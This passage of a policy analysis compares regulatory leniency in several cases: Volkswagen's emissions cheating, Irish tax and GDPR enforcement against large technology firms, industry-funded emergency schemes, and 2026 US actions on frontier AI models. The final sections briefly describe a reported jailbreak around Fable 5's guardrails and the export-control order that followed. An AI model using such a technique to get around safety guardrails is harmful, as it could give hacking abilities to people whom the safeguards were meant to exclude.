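Volkswagen told American regulators that a recall would fix its cars' excess emissions. California's air regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained why, and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating on emissions tests.

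Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves new cars, had not caught Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, even though scientists at the European Commission had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in tests. After American regulators announced the cheating, the authority ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in Germany but did not fine Volkswagen. In 2023 a German court ruled that the authority had unlawfully approved a software update for some of those cars, because the new software still reduced the pollution controls in ordinary weather.

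A wish to protect Germany's largest manufacturing industry explains this record better than Lower Saxony's Volkswagen shares do. The authority answers to the federal transport ministry, and the federal government has owned no Volkswagen shares since 1988. Italy behaved similarly in 2016, when it defended Fiat Chrysler against German accusations of cheating on emissions, though it owned no part of the company.

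Lower Saxony, a Volkswagen shareholder, had a mixed record of holding the company to account. In 2015 its premier let Volkswagen check a speech about the emissions scandal before he gave it to the state parliament, saying he needed to avoid factual mistakes that could harm the company in court. But in 2018 the state's prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went into the state budget. Lower Saxony bore only about €120 million of the cost as a shareholder, so it gained far more than it lost.

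American regulators had less to lose by being strict, since Volkswagen is a foreign company and few Americans drove diesel cars. But they had been strict with American companies too. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency penalised seven makers of truck engines, most of them American, for using similar devices. That experience probably helped it recognise what Volkswagen had done.

### Ireland's dependence on a few taxpayers

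Ireland is the closest existing parallel to a government that depends on AI companies for revenue. Corporation tax supplied almost a third of its tax revenue in 2025, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Ten companies paid 56 per cent of the corporation tax.

Cronin (2026), writing for Ireland's budget watchdog in *More concentration, more risk*, estimates that three corporate groups paid about €13 billion in corporation tax in 2024, or 46 per cent of the total, and that two technology groups alone paid almost €11 billion. If those two paid the same share of corporation tax in 2025, they supplied about an eighth of all Irish tax revenue. The watchdog doesn't name the three groups, but the Irish Examiner's *Ireland exposed as 46% of corporation tax comes from three firms* reports that they are understood to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug company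 Eli Lilly.

Cronin lists tighter regulation and disappointing returns on AI investments among the developments that could sharply reduce the technology companies' profits. He recommends that the Irish government save more than the 13 per cent of corporation tax it plans to put aside between 2026 and 2030. Ireland spends most of its corporation tax, unlike Norway with its oil money, so a sudden loss would hurt its public services.

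In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages and ordered it to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax. That was nearly twice the corporation tax Ireland received from all companies that year. The Irish government challenged the order in court, arguing that it had given Apple no special treatment and that the Commission was interfering in national tax policy. The government also wanted to reassure foreign companies that its tax system was predictable.

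Ireland's refusal to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple makes more sense as regulatory competition than as a pursuit of quick revenue. It was willing to give up a large sum to protect the taxes it expected from companies that might otherwise leave. The EU's highest court ruled against Ireland in September 2024, and Revenue's figures imply that about €12.7 billion had reached the treasury by the end of 2025. Excluding that money, corporation tax receipts still grew by 17 per cent in 2025. There was no immediate mass departure of companies, but one year is too short to rule out later departures.

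The dispute was about tax, not safety. It shows that depending on a company for revenue can make a government defer to it, even at great cost to the government's budget, and that an outside authority can overrule the government.

### Draft fines and final fines

Ireland also has to enforce EU privacy law against many of these companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, puts the regulator in the country of a company's European headquarters in charge of cases that affect several countries. For Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission is legally independent, but the government appoints its leaders and decides its budget.

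The lead regulator sends its draft decision to its counterparts in the other countries concerned, which can object. If it doesn't accept their objections, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) explains that the board normally needs a two-thirds majority to overrule a draft, but only a simple majority if it misses its deadline. The drafts are valuable evidence because they show what the host country's regulator proposed before other countries intervened.

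| Case | Ireland's draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's use of data for advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States (2023) | Suspension of transfers, no fine | Suspension and €1.2 billion |

Meta owns both WhatsApp and Facebook. Eight regulators objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* says the board then gave "a clear instruction" to increase the fine. The final fine was at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed.

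In the advertising case, the complainant published the draft range for the fine, and NDTV then reported it. The final fine was about six times the top of that range. Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m* describes a similarly sharp increase, to €180 million, for Instagram, which Meta also owns.

Part of the increase came from a disagreement about the law. Ireland's draft accepted that Facebook could use people's data for personalised advertising because they had agreed to its terms of service, and criticised the company mainly for explaining this badly. The board rejected that argument and told Ireland to add a violation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Binding Decision 3/2022 on Meta Ireland’s Facebook behavioural advertising processing* records. The lower draft fine therefore covered fewer violations. But Ireland's reading of the law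 would also have let Meta continue a very profitable practice, probably worth more to the company than the difference between the fines.

Ireland's regulator was less clearly lenient in the case about data transfers to the United States. It had already proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data there, which threatened the company's whole European service. The regulator argued that a fine would add no useful deterrent, and that Meta had acted in good faith while the law was unclear. The Austrian, German, Spanish and French regulators agreed with the suspension but also wanted a fine for past violations. Austria's regulator warned that without a fine, other companies might conclude that breaking the law was worthwhile.

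Later events supported the objectors. The EU approved a new legal arrangement for sending data to America before the suspension took effect, and Meta never had to stop the transfers. So under Ireland's draft, the company would have faced no financial penalty for years of unlawful transfers.

### Why the drafts were low

Irish fines go to the Irish treasury, so the larger fines that other countries sought would have brought Ireland more money. A regulator that wanted to help the treasury in the short term would have proposed the largest fine it could defend. If fiscal dependence affected the drafts, it did so as in the Apple case, through fear of losing companies that pay tax every year.

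There is no public evidence that an Irish minister asked the commission to be lenient with any company. The commission may simply have been cautious about defending large fines in court. It may also have expected other regulators to raise its proposed fines. The regulators that objected had their own reasons to be severe, since they could take credit for a large fine without risking jobs or tax revenue at home.

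A French case suggests that a regulator can be lenient with a local company even when its government doesn't depend on that company for revenue. In 2022 France's privacy regulator proposed fining the hotel group Accor €100,000. Poland's regulator objected, the board sided with Poland, and the final fine was €600,000. The proportional increase was about the same as in the Facebook advertising case, although Accor pays a tiny share of French taxes. This is only one small case, but it weakens the argument that Ireland proposed low fines because of its tax revenue.

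Apple and Microsoft are thought to pay the most Irish tax, but the three cases in the table concerned Meta. If fear of losing tax revenue explained the drafts, Ireland would probably be most lenient towards Apple and Microsoft. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, €310 million. It has not fined Apple a comparable amount, but Apple also relies less on advertising that tracks people.

### Ireland's answer to its critics

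Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in GDPR fines by early 2026, almost four times as much as second-placed France, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. It had also imposed eight of the ten largest fines. Its defenders see this as proof that it isn't lenient.

Ireland's higher total is less impressive than it looks because Ireland, unlike France, leads the cases against most of the largest technology companies. Other countries also deserve some of the credit, since the board's interventions added at least €1.5 billion to the fines in the three cases in the table, or about 38 per cent of Ireland's total. Without that money, Ireland would still have imposed about €2.5 billion, more than twice France's total.

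Ireland has also given the commission more money. Its annual budget rose from less than €2 million in 2014, when it worked from a small office beside a convenience shop in Portarlington, to more than €26 million in 2023. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). A government that wanted a weak regulator could have kept it small. But the workload has grown too, with 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 per cent more than the year before. Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* reports that some of the increase came from people using AI tools to write complaints.

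The commission's more recent draft decisions seem to have been tougher. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million, and in 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for sending European users' data to China. No other regulator objected to the drafts in those cases. The commission may have learned from the board's earlier decisions what other regulators would accept, in which case outside review changed the commission's behaviour as well as individual fines. Better staffing could also explain the tougher drafts.

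In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, became one of the three leaders of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Privacy groups protested, although her career in the industry doesn't prove that she will be lenient.

### Fines that companies have not paid

By September 2026 the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal first. Mondaq reports that Ireland's High Court suspended the order for TikTok to stop sending data to China, and later asked the commission to reconsider it.

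This delay makes the fines a weaker deterrent. A company that can postpone a fine for years can use the money in the meantime, and may have replaced the offending product by the time it pays. The delay isn't evidence that the commission is lenient, because companies have a right to appeal and judges decide how long appeals take.

Investigations are also slow. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The complaints dated back as far as 2018, and Google had already changed several of its practices, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers to America in June 2013, almost ten years before the final decision. Companies cause some of this delay. When Ireland opened its own inquiry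 into the transfers in 2020, Facebook challenged it in court within two weeks, and the judges took eight months to reject the challenge.

Other countries find it harder to correct a slow regulator than a lenient draft, because the board usually has nothing to review until the draft arrives. They can act alone in an emergency. Norway did so in July 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta's personalised advertising, and the board extended the ban across Europe that autumn. In 2025 the EU also agreed on deadlines for cross-border investigations, which will apply from 2027.

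Ireland's Data Protection Commission now uses privacy law to investigate AI companies too, and its inquiries include X's use of Europeans' posts to train AI models. But the EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of where a developer chooses to have its headquarters.

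## Who paid for emergency response in other industries

Irish fines can take years to collect, but a crew containing an oil spill needs money within hours. Some governments have raised that money by charging the industry in advance, and others by making every company promise to share the bill after an accident. Where they did neither, or stopped, taxpayers have covered much of the cost.

### A charge on every barrel of oil

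The US Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986, but oil companies paid no tax into it until January 1990. By then the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The tax started at 5 cents a barrel and later rose to 9 cents, about 0.13 per cent of the price of a $70 barrel. It raised an average of $500 million a year, according to Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018).

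The Coast Guard runs the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) explains that up to $150 million a year is available for spills without a new vote in Congress. The government then bills whoever caused the spill and returns the money to the fund. Under certain conditions, the law caps what a company owes, and a company that spends more than its cap can claim the difference from the fund. The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill, so that a single disaster doesn't empty it.

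BP and the other companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon disaster paid about $67 billion, roughly 45 times the fund's limit. The limit didn't matter because they paid directly. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt long before paying that much, and the fund could have covered only a small fraction of the damage.

Congress has let the tax lapse three times: from the end of 1994 until 2006, during 2019, and again on 31 December 2025, as the IRS announced. The fund was down to $485 million after the first lapse, but by the end of fiscal 2024 it held $9.6 billion and was earning more in interest than it had recently been spending. An opinion article in Common Dreams nonetheless called the latest lapse a tax break that leaves the country exposed to major spills.

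### Reactor owners who insure one another

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the American nuclear industry had barely begun. The law capped what a reactor's owner would have to pay the public after an accident, which helped persuade private companies to invest. In return, owners have to arrange cover up to the cap. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how this works today:

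- Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
- If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- If that might not be enough either, a court can add a surcharge of 5 per cent.

Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total before the surcharge at $15.5 billion ($500 million plus 95 times $158 million). The surcharge brings it to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help.

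Owners pay the shared part only after an accident, so there is no tax that could lapse and no fund that a government could spend on something else. A company with four reactors could owe $632 million for a mistake at another company's plant, which gives it a reason to care how carefully other owners work. However, the scheme depends on owners being able to pay. If a disaster led the government to shut similar reactors across the country, many owners would lose income just when they had to pay.

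The cap is also a subsidy, because victims or the public would bear any costs above it. An accident as costly as Deepwater Horizon would cost four times what the pool could pay. That weakens an owner's reason to guard against the worst accidents, though it may give the government, as the insurer of last resort, more reason to regulate.

The scheme's main test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs. The private insurance then available was $140 million, so the other reactor owners owed nothing. The accident also raised concern that an owner might be unable to clean up its own site, and the NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion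 of separate insurance for cleanup.

Reactor owners pay for routine oversight too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget for 2026 is $971.5 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Under its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the commission charges companies for specific work, such as reviewing an application, and recovers most of the remaining cost through annual fees. Cutting inspectors would therefore save the treasury very little. But a government can also promote the industry by lowering the fees. The commission now charges applicants for advanced reactors $154 an hour for some work, less than half the normal rate of $337.

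### Banks that paid in advance

European governments spent heavily on rescuing banks in the 2008 financial crisis. The EU later made banks pay into a fund for future failures. This Single Resolution Fund helps to wind up or restructure failing banks in the 21 countries of the EU's banking union. Banks paid into it every year for eight years, including €11.3 billion in the last year, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). A&O Shearman's *SRB will not impose SRF levies on banks for 2026* (2026) notes that the fund is a last resort, used only after other options such as making a bank's own investors absorb its losses.

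The fund's target is at least 1 per cent of the deposits that national guarantee schemes protect. The Single Resolution Board announced that the fund held over €81 billion at the end of 2025, enough to meet the target, so banks owed nothing for the third year running. The board checks the balance every year, and the levy stops when the fund is full. The American oil tax instead ends on a date that Congress set years earlier, regardless of how much money is in the oil fund.

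EU law sets the levy, so a finance minister can't waive it to please her country's banks. Banks in all 21 countries pay into the same fund, which gives each government a reason to object if another country's banks pay too little.

### Investigators who cannot regulate

Emergency response also includes finding out what went wrong. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. In 1974, Congress made the NTSB fully independent. The board can demand documents and testimony, but it can't write rules or punish anyone. Instead, it makes recommendations, and it had issued 15,682 by September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*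 (2026).

The NTSB can criticise regulators more easily because it has no regulatory power, so it never approved the aircraft or flight path it is investigating. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB soon sent urgent recommendations to the FAA. The FAA was not legally required to accept them, but the NTSB chair told Congress that the FAA had done so swiftly.

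Taxpayers fund the NTSB, and Congress votes on its budget every year. In 2025 the NTSB's chair testified that the agency had kept its staff while other federal agencies were making cuts, FLYING reported. But departures and a hiring freeze reduced its workforce from a high of 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 by the end of September 2025.

The Chemical Safety Board does the same kind of work after chemical accidents, but it has faced repeated attempts to close it. The White House's 2026 budget request was President Trump's sixth attempt across his two terms, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*. A budget document from the previous year, quoted by AIHA (2025), an association of workplace-health specialists, said that the board duplicated other agencies and recommended policies it had "no authority to create or enforce".

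The NTSB has no such authority either, so this can't fully explain why the White House treats the two boards differently. Part of the reason may be that members of Congress fly every week and few live beside a chemical plant. Congress rejected the first five attempts to close the chemical board, but in May 2026 a House subcommittee approved cutting its budget by more than 41 per cent.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

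In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a similar board for major cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members came from government and private companies. It completed three reviews, the most important of which concerned Chinese hackers who stole tens of thousands of emails from senior American officials' Microsoft accounts in 2023. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the theft and criticised its security culture. According to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025), Microsoft's chief executive responded by telling the whole company to put security first. Greene led the team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board, so he isn't neutral, but the company's response is documented.

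On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees in a memo citing a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. One of these committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was then investigating how Chinese hackers had got into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. It never finished that review. By September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, though Biden's order establishing the board was still in force.

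The memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to protect the telecommunications companies. It does show how easily a government can stop an investigation by a board that exists only by presidential order. Closing the Chemical Safety Board is harder because the White House has to persuade Congress to stop funding it.

Greene also thinks the board's design was flawed because it reported through the government's main cyber-defence agency, which helps companies during an attack. Some victims of the telecommunications hack feared that the agency would pass whatever they said to the board, and they were more willing to talk to the FBI. He wants the board to be separate from the agency and to have a limited power to compel evidence. The same problem could arise if CAISI helped an AI developer contain an incident and also investigated who was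 to blame.

### The tax that lapsed for 26 years

In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a fund to clean up toxic sites whose polluters couldn't pay. Taxes on oil and chemicals supplied most of its money, and in 1986 Congress added a small tax on large companies' income. All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund had used up that revenue by the end of fiscal 2003, and general taxpayers then covered most of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). An opinion article in Tax Notes (2021) argued that uncertain funding had slowed the cleanup considerably.

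Congress brought back the chemical tax in July 2022, at double the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023. The government expected about $2.5 billion from the two taxes in fiscal 2024, but a later estimate put the figure at $1.2 billion. The chemical tax accounted for most of the shortfall, bringing in $473 million instead of $1.69 billion.

Companies reasonably object that they owe these taxes even if they never polluted anything. A company that did pollute can owe both the tax and the full cost of its own cleanup. Supporters reply that somebody has to pay to clean up after polluters that no longer exist, and that it is fairer to charge the industry than the general public.

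### Abandoned oil wells

American oil companies have to plug their wells with cement when the wells stop producing. States also make each company post a bond, which the state can keep if the company abandons its wells. *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, an investigation by ProPublica and Capital & Main, found that the 15 states with nearly all of the country's oil and gas production held $2.7 billion in bonds. Plugging and cleaning up all their wells would cost $151.3 billion, so the bonds cover less than 2 per cent. That comparison assumes the states would do all the work, but in practice companies plug most wells themselves.

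New Mexico expects to spend between $700 million and $1.6 billion on wells that companies have abandoned or may soon abandon, but it holds only $117 million in bonds, according to the New Mexico Legislative Finance Committee's *Orphaned Wells* (2025). The state can use a company's bond only for that company's wells. A company can cover all its active wells with a single bond of at most $250,000, but plugging one well costs the state about $163,000. Large companies tend to sell ageing wells to smaller companies, which then save money by going bankrupt and forfeiting the bond.

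New Mexico doesn't always collect the full value of the bonds that companies post to cover plugging abandoned wells. Canyon E&P abandoned 227 wells in 2015, and the state has spent at least $10 million plugging them. The state held $957,000 in bonds from the company but has recovered only $304,000. Since 2000, it has collected about $870,000 in bonds from all companies combined.

Fiscal dependence looks like an obvious reason that a New Mexico bill to raise the maximum bond to $10 million failed in 2024. Oil and gas typically supply more than a quarter of the state's general budget, and the state has tied that money to its schools. State representative Joanne Ferrary, who has worked on oil legislation, blamed the bill's failure on the industry's lobbying and the threat of losing its taxes and royalties. "We do get a lot of money from them," she told ProPublica.

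But governments that depend less on oil have done no better. Kansas lets most companies pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, which leaves it with less than $13 per unplugged well. The federal government gets a tiny share of its revenue from oil. Yet until it changed its rules in 2024, its bonds would have paid to plug fewer than one in 100 wells on federal land, according to ProPublica's *Oil Companies Must Set Aside More Money to Plug Wells*. North Dakota relies heavily on oil taxes and does better than New Mexico, although it aims to cover only 10 per cent of future costs. Lobbying probably explains these shortfalls better than oil revenue does. An environmental lawyer who helped write the New Mexico bill and similar ones elsewhere told New Mexico Political Report that he had watched the industry defeat them.

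New Mexico's State Land Office has been stricter. It leases public land to oil companies, so it earns money from drilling but is also left with the damaged land. Since 2020 it has pressed leaseholders to clean up, sometimes in court, and it credits this with getting companies to plug 650 wells. The legislature's analysts point out that companies might have plugged many of those wells anyway.

Not every well is worth plugging at the current price. *Orphaned Wells* found large, unexplained differences in what the state paid for similar jobs. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, a 2026 working paper from the research group Resources for the Future, put the total cost of plugging in six states at roughly $145 million and the benefits at $30 to $40 million. It warned that the data were poor, and found that plugging the worst leaks first would usually be worthwhile.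 A state that spends little on plugging may therefore be making a sensible choice about some wells, but the companies should still pay to plug the others.

### Timing, votes and liability caps

| Arrangement | Who pays | What prompted it | Size | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil spill fund | Oil companies, per barrel | Exxon Valdez spill | $9.6 billion (2024) | Tax lapsed 1995–2006, in 2019 and from 2026 |
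| US nuclear pool | Reactor owners, mostly after an accident | Investors' fear of liability | About $16 billion per accident | None for existing reactors |
| EU bank fund | Banks, in advance | 2008 financial crisis | €81 billion (2025) | None; levies pause when the fund is full |
| Superfund | Oil and chemical companies; taxpayers during the lapse | Abandoned toxic sites | About $1.2 billion a year | Taxes lapsed 1996–2022 |
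| Well bonds in 15 states | Well operators | Risk that operators walk away | $2.7 billion, for $151.3 billion of work | None, but far too small |
| NTSB | Taxpayers | New transport department | $145 million a year | None |

Companies usually started paying only after a disaster. The nuclear scheme was set up before one, because the government wanted a nuclear industry and investors were afraid to build it. A government that wants to promote an industry may therefore prepare for accidents early if fear of them is holding the industry back. That fear doesn't seem to be holding AI back, since frontier developers have raised tens of billions of dollars without any cap on their liability.

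Annual funding votes are a risk, but the NTSB has been funded this way for half a century, perhaps because it costs little and people care about plane crashes. Expiry dates on taxes have done more damage. A tax can expire without a vote, whereas Congress has to act to cut the NTSB's budget, which gives opponents a chance to campaign against the cut.

A cap on liability may help an industry accept a charge, but it doesn't guarantee that the charge will last. Reactor owners keep their cap only by staying in the insurance scheme, while oil companies kept theirs each time their tax lapsed. The Superfund taxes came with no cap and lapsed for the longest, but European banks got no cap either and filled their fund on schedule.

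The small companies that buy old wells would gain little from a cap on liability, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. Such a bargain would interest them only if a state first made them carry insurance or post a bond large enough to pay for the work.

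## AI safety rules and their enforcement so far

Most of the binding safety rules for frontier AI developers are less than two years old, whereas oil companies and reactor owners have worked under safety laws for decades. Governments have relied at least as much on requests to AI developers and promises from them. The US federal government has no safety rule for frontier developers, but in June 2026 it made one of them withdraw its two most powerful models. California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, has passed the kind of rules that the federal government wants to override.

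### The federal order against state laws

The United States briefly required AI developers to report their safety tests of the largest models. President Biden imposed this duty in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The government's income from AI did not change that day, so a change of politics explains the reversal better than revenue does.

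The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December, directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny the states that had them part of their broadband grants. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.

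A president can't cancel a state law by himself. Congress can override one and a court can strike one down, so the order's effect depends on lawsuits and on how much states need the grants. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, wrote that expected legal hurdles made its full effect uncertain. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not dangerous models.

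The order could still affect safety rules, because the president also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. He allowed for other exemptions but didn't name catastrophic risk. The administration's March 2026 proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress passed it without a federal safety rule, frontier developers would face almost no binding duties in the United States.

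Trump justified the December order by saying that America is in a race with its adversaries, and he credited his earlier deregulation with trillions of dollars of investment. He didn't mention tax revenue. The order is therefore evidence that a government can want lenient rules to attract investment and compete with rivals, but it doesn't show whether gains to the treasury influenced the decision.

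### A voluntary review before release

In 2026 the administration began to worry that new models could help hackers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

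An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). If so, the episode fits Stigler's theory of capture better than an explanation based on revenue.

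Under the June order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement for new models. Officials could still use another law to block a model, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

The agencies had 60 days to design the review. In early September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was still urging the president to publish the result. Leniency is hard to study because there is no public record of which models officials tested or what faults they let pass.

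### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable is the public version, with extra guardrails, and Mythos is the less restricted version for selected organisations. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

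The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's guardrails that officials feared would give the public the hacking abilities of Mythos. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if Anthropic's sales fell. That makes its warning more credible, though Amazon may still have misjudged how serious the fault was.

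Sacks said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. He compared the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new models.

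The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, which according to Rozenshtein was the first time the government had done so. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a private letter, called an "is informed" notice, after which the company needs a licence for whatever exports the letter describes. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

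The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the main regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Export law also applies only when someone releases technology, and Fable's users see its answers but not its source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

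The department eased the order in stages. In late June, a second letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. *Anthropic Export Controls*, published by the AZB, a minor news site, adds that the company promised to report malicious use and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

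This was the strictest action any American authority had taken against a frontier developer, but there was no safety rule to enforce. Officials justified it on national security grounds. A safety rule might also cover the underlying fault, guardrails that didn't hold, but under such a rule Anthropic would have known the standard in advance and could have challenged the finding. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

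The episode is evidence against the simplest version of the leniency thesis. *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026) cites a Semafor report that, before the dispute began, senior officials had discussed taking shares in the leading AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent liked the idea of putting the shares into savings accounts for children, and Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. Lutnick's department then shut off one of those companies' best products for 18 days. A government that already owned a large part of Anthropic might have hesitated, but this one had not decided whether to buy shares and had little to lose.

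The administration may also have had a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, the order is weak evidence of how they would treat a company they liked.

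### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later the government restricted another developer on national security grounds, this time without using any legal power. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials again feared that foreign militaries or spies could use the model to find weaknesses in software.

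According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". But chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

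According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a rival's models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

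The government treated OpenAI similarly, which weakens the suspicion that its order against Anthropic was only a punishment. It gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, possibly because Anthropic had refused an earlier request, if Sacks's account is correct. Neither case supports the idea that the government spares developers because they bring in money. But both involved short delays, and a fault that took six months to fix would have been a much harder test of the government's willingness to hurt its own industry.

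### The White House Accord and the Federal Trade Commission

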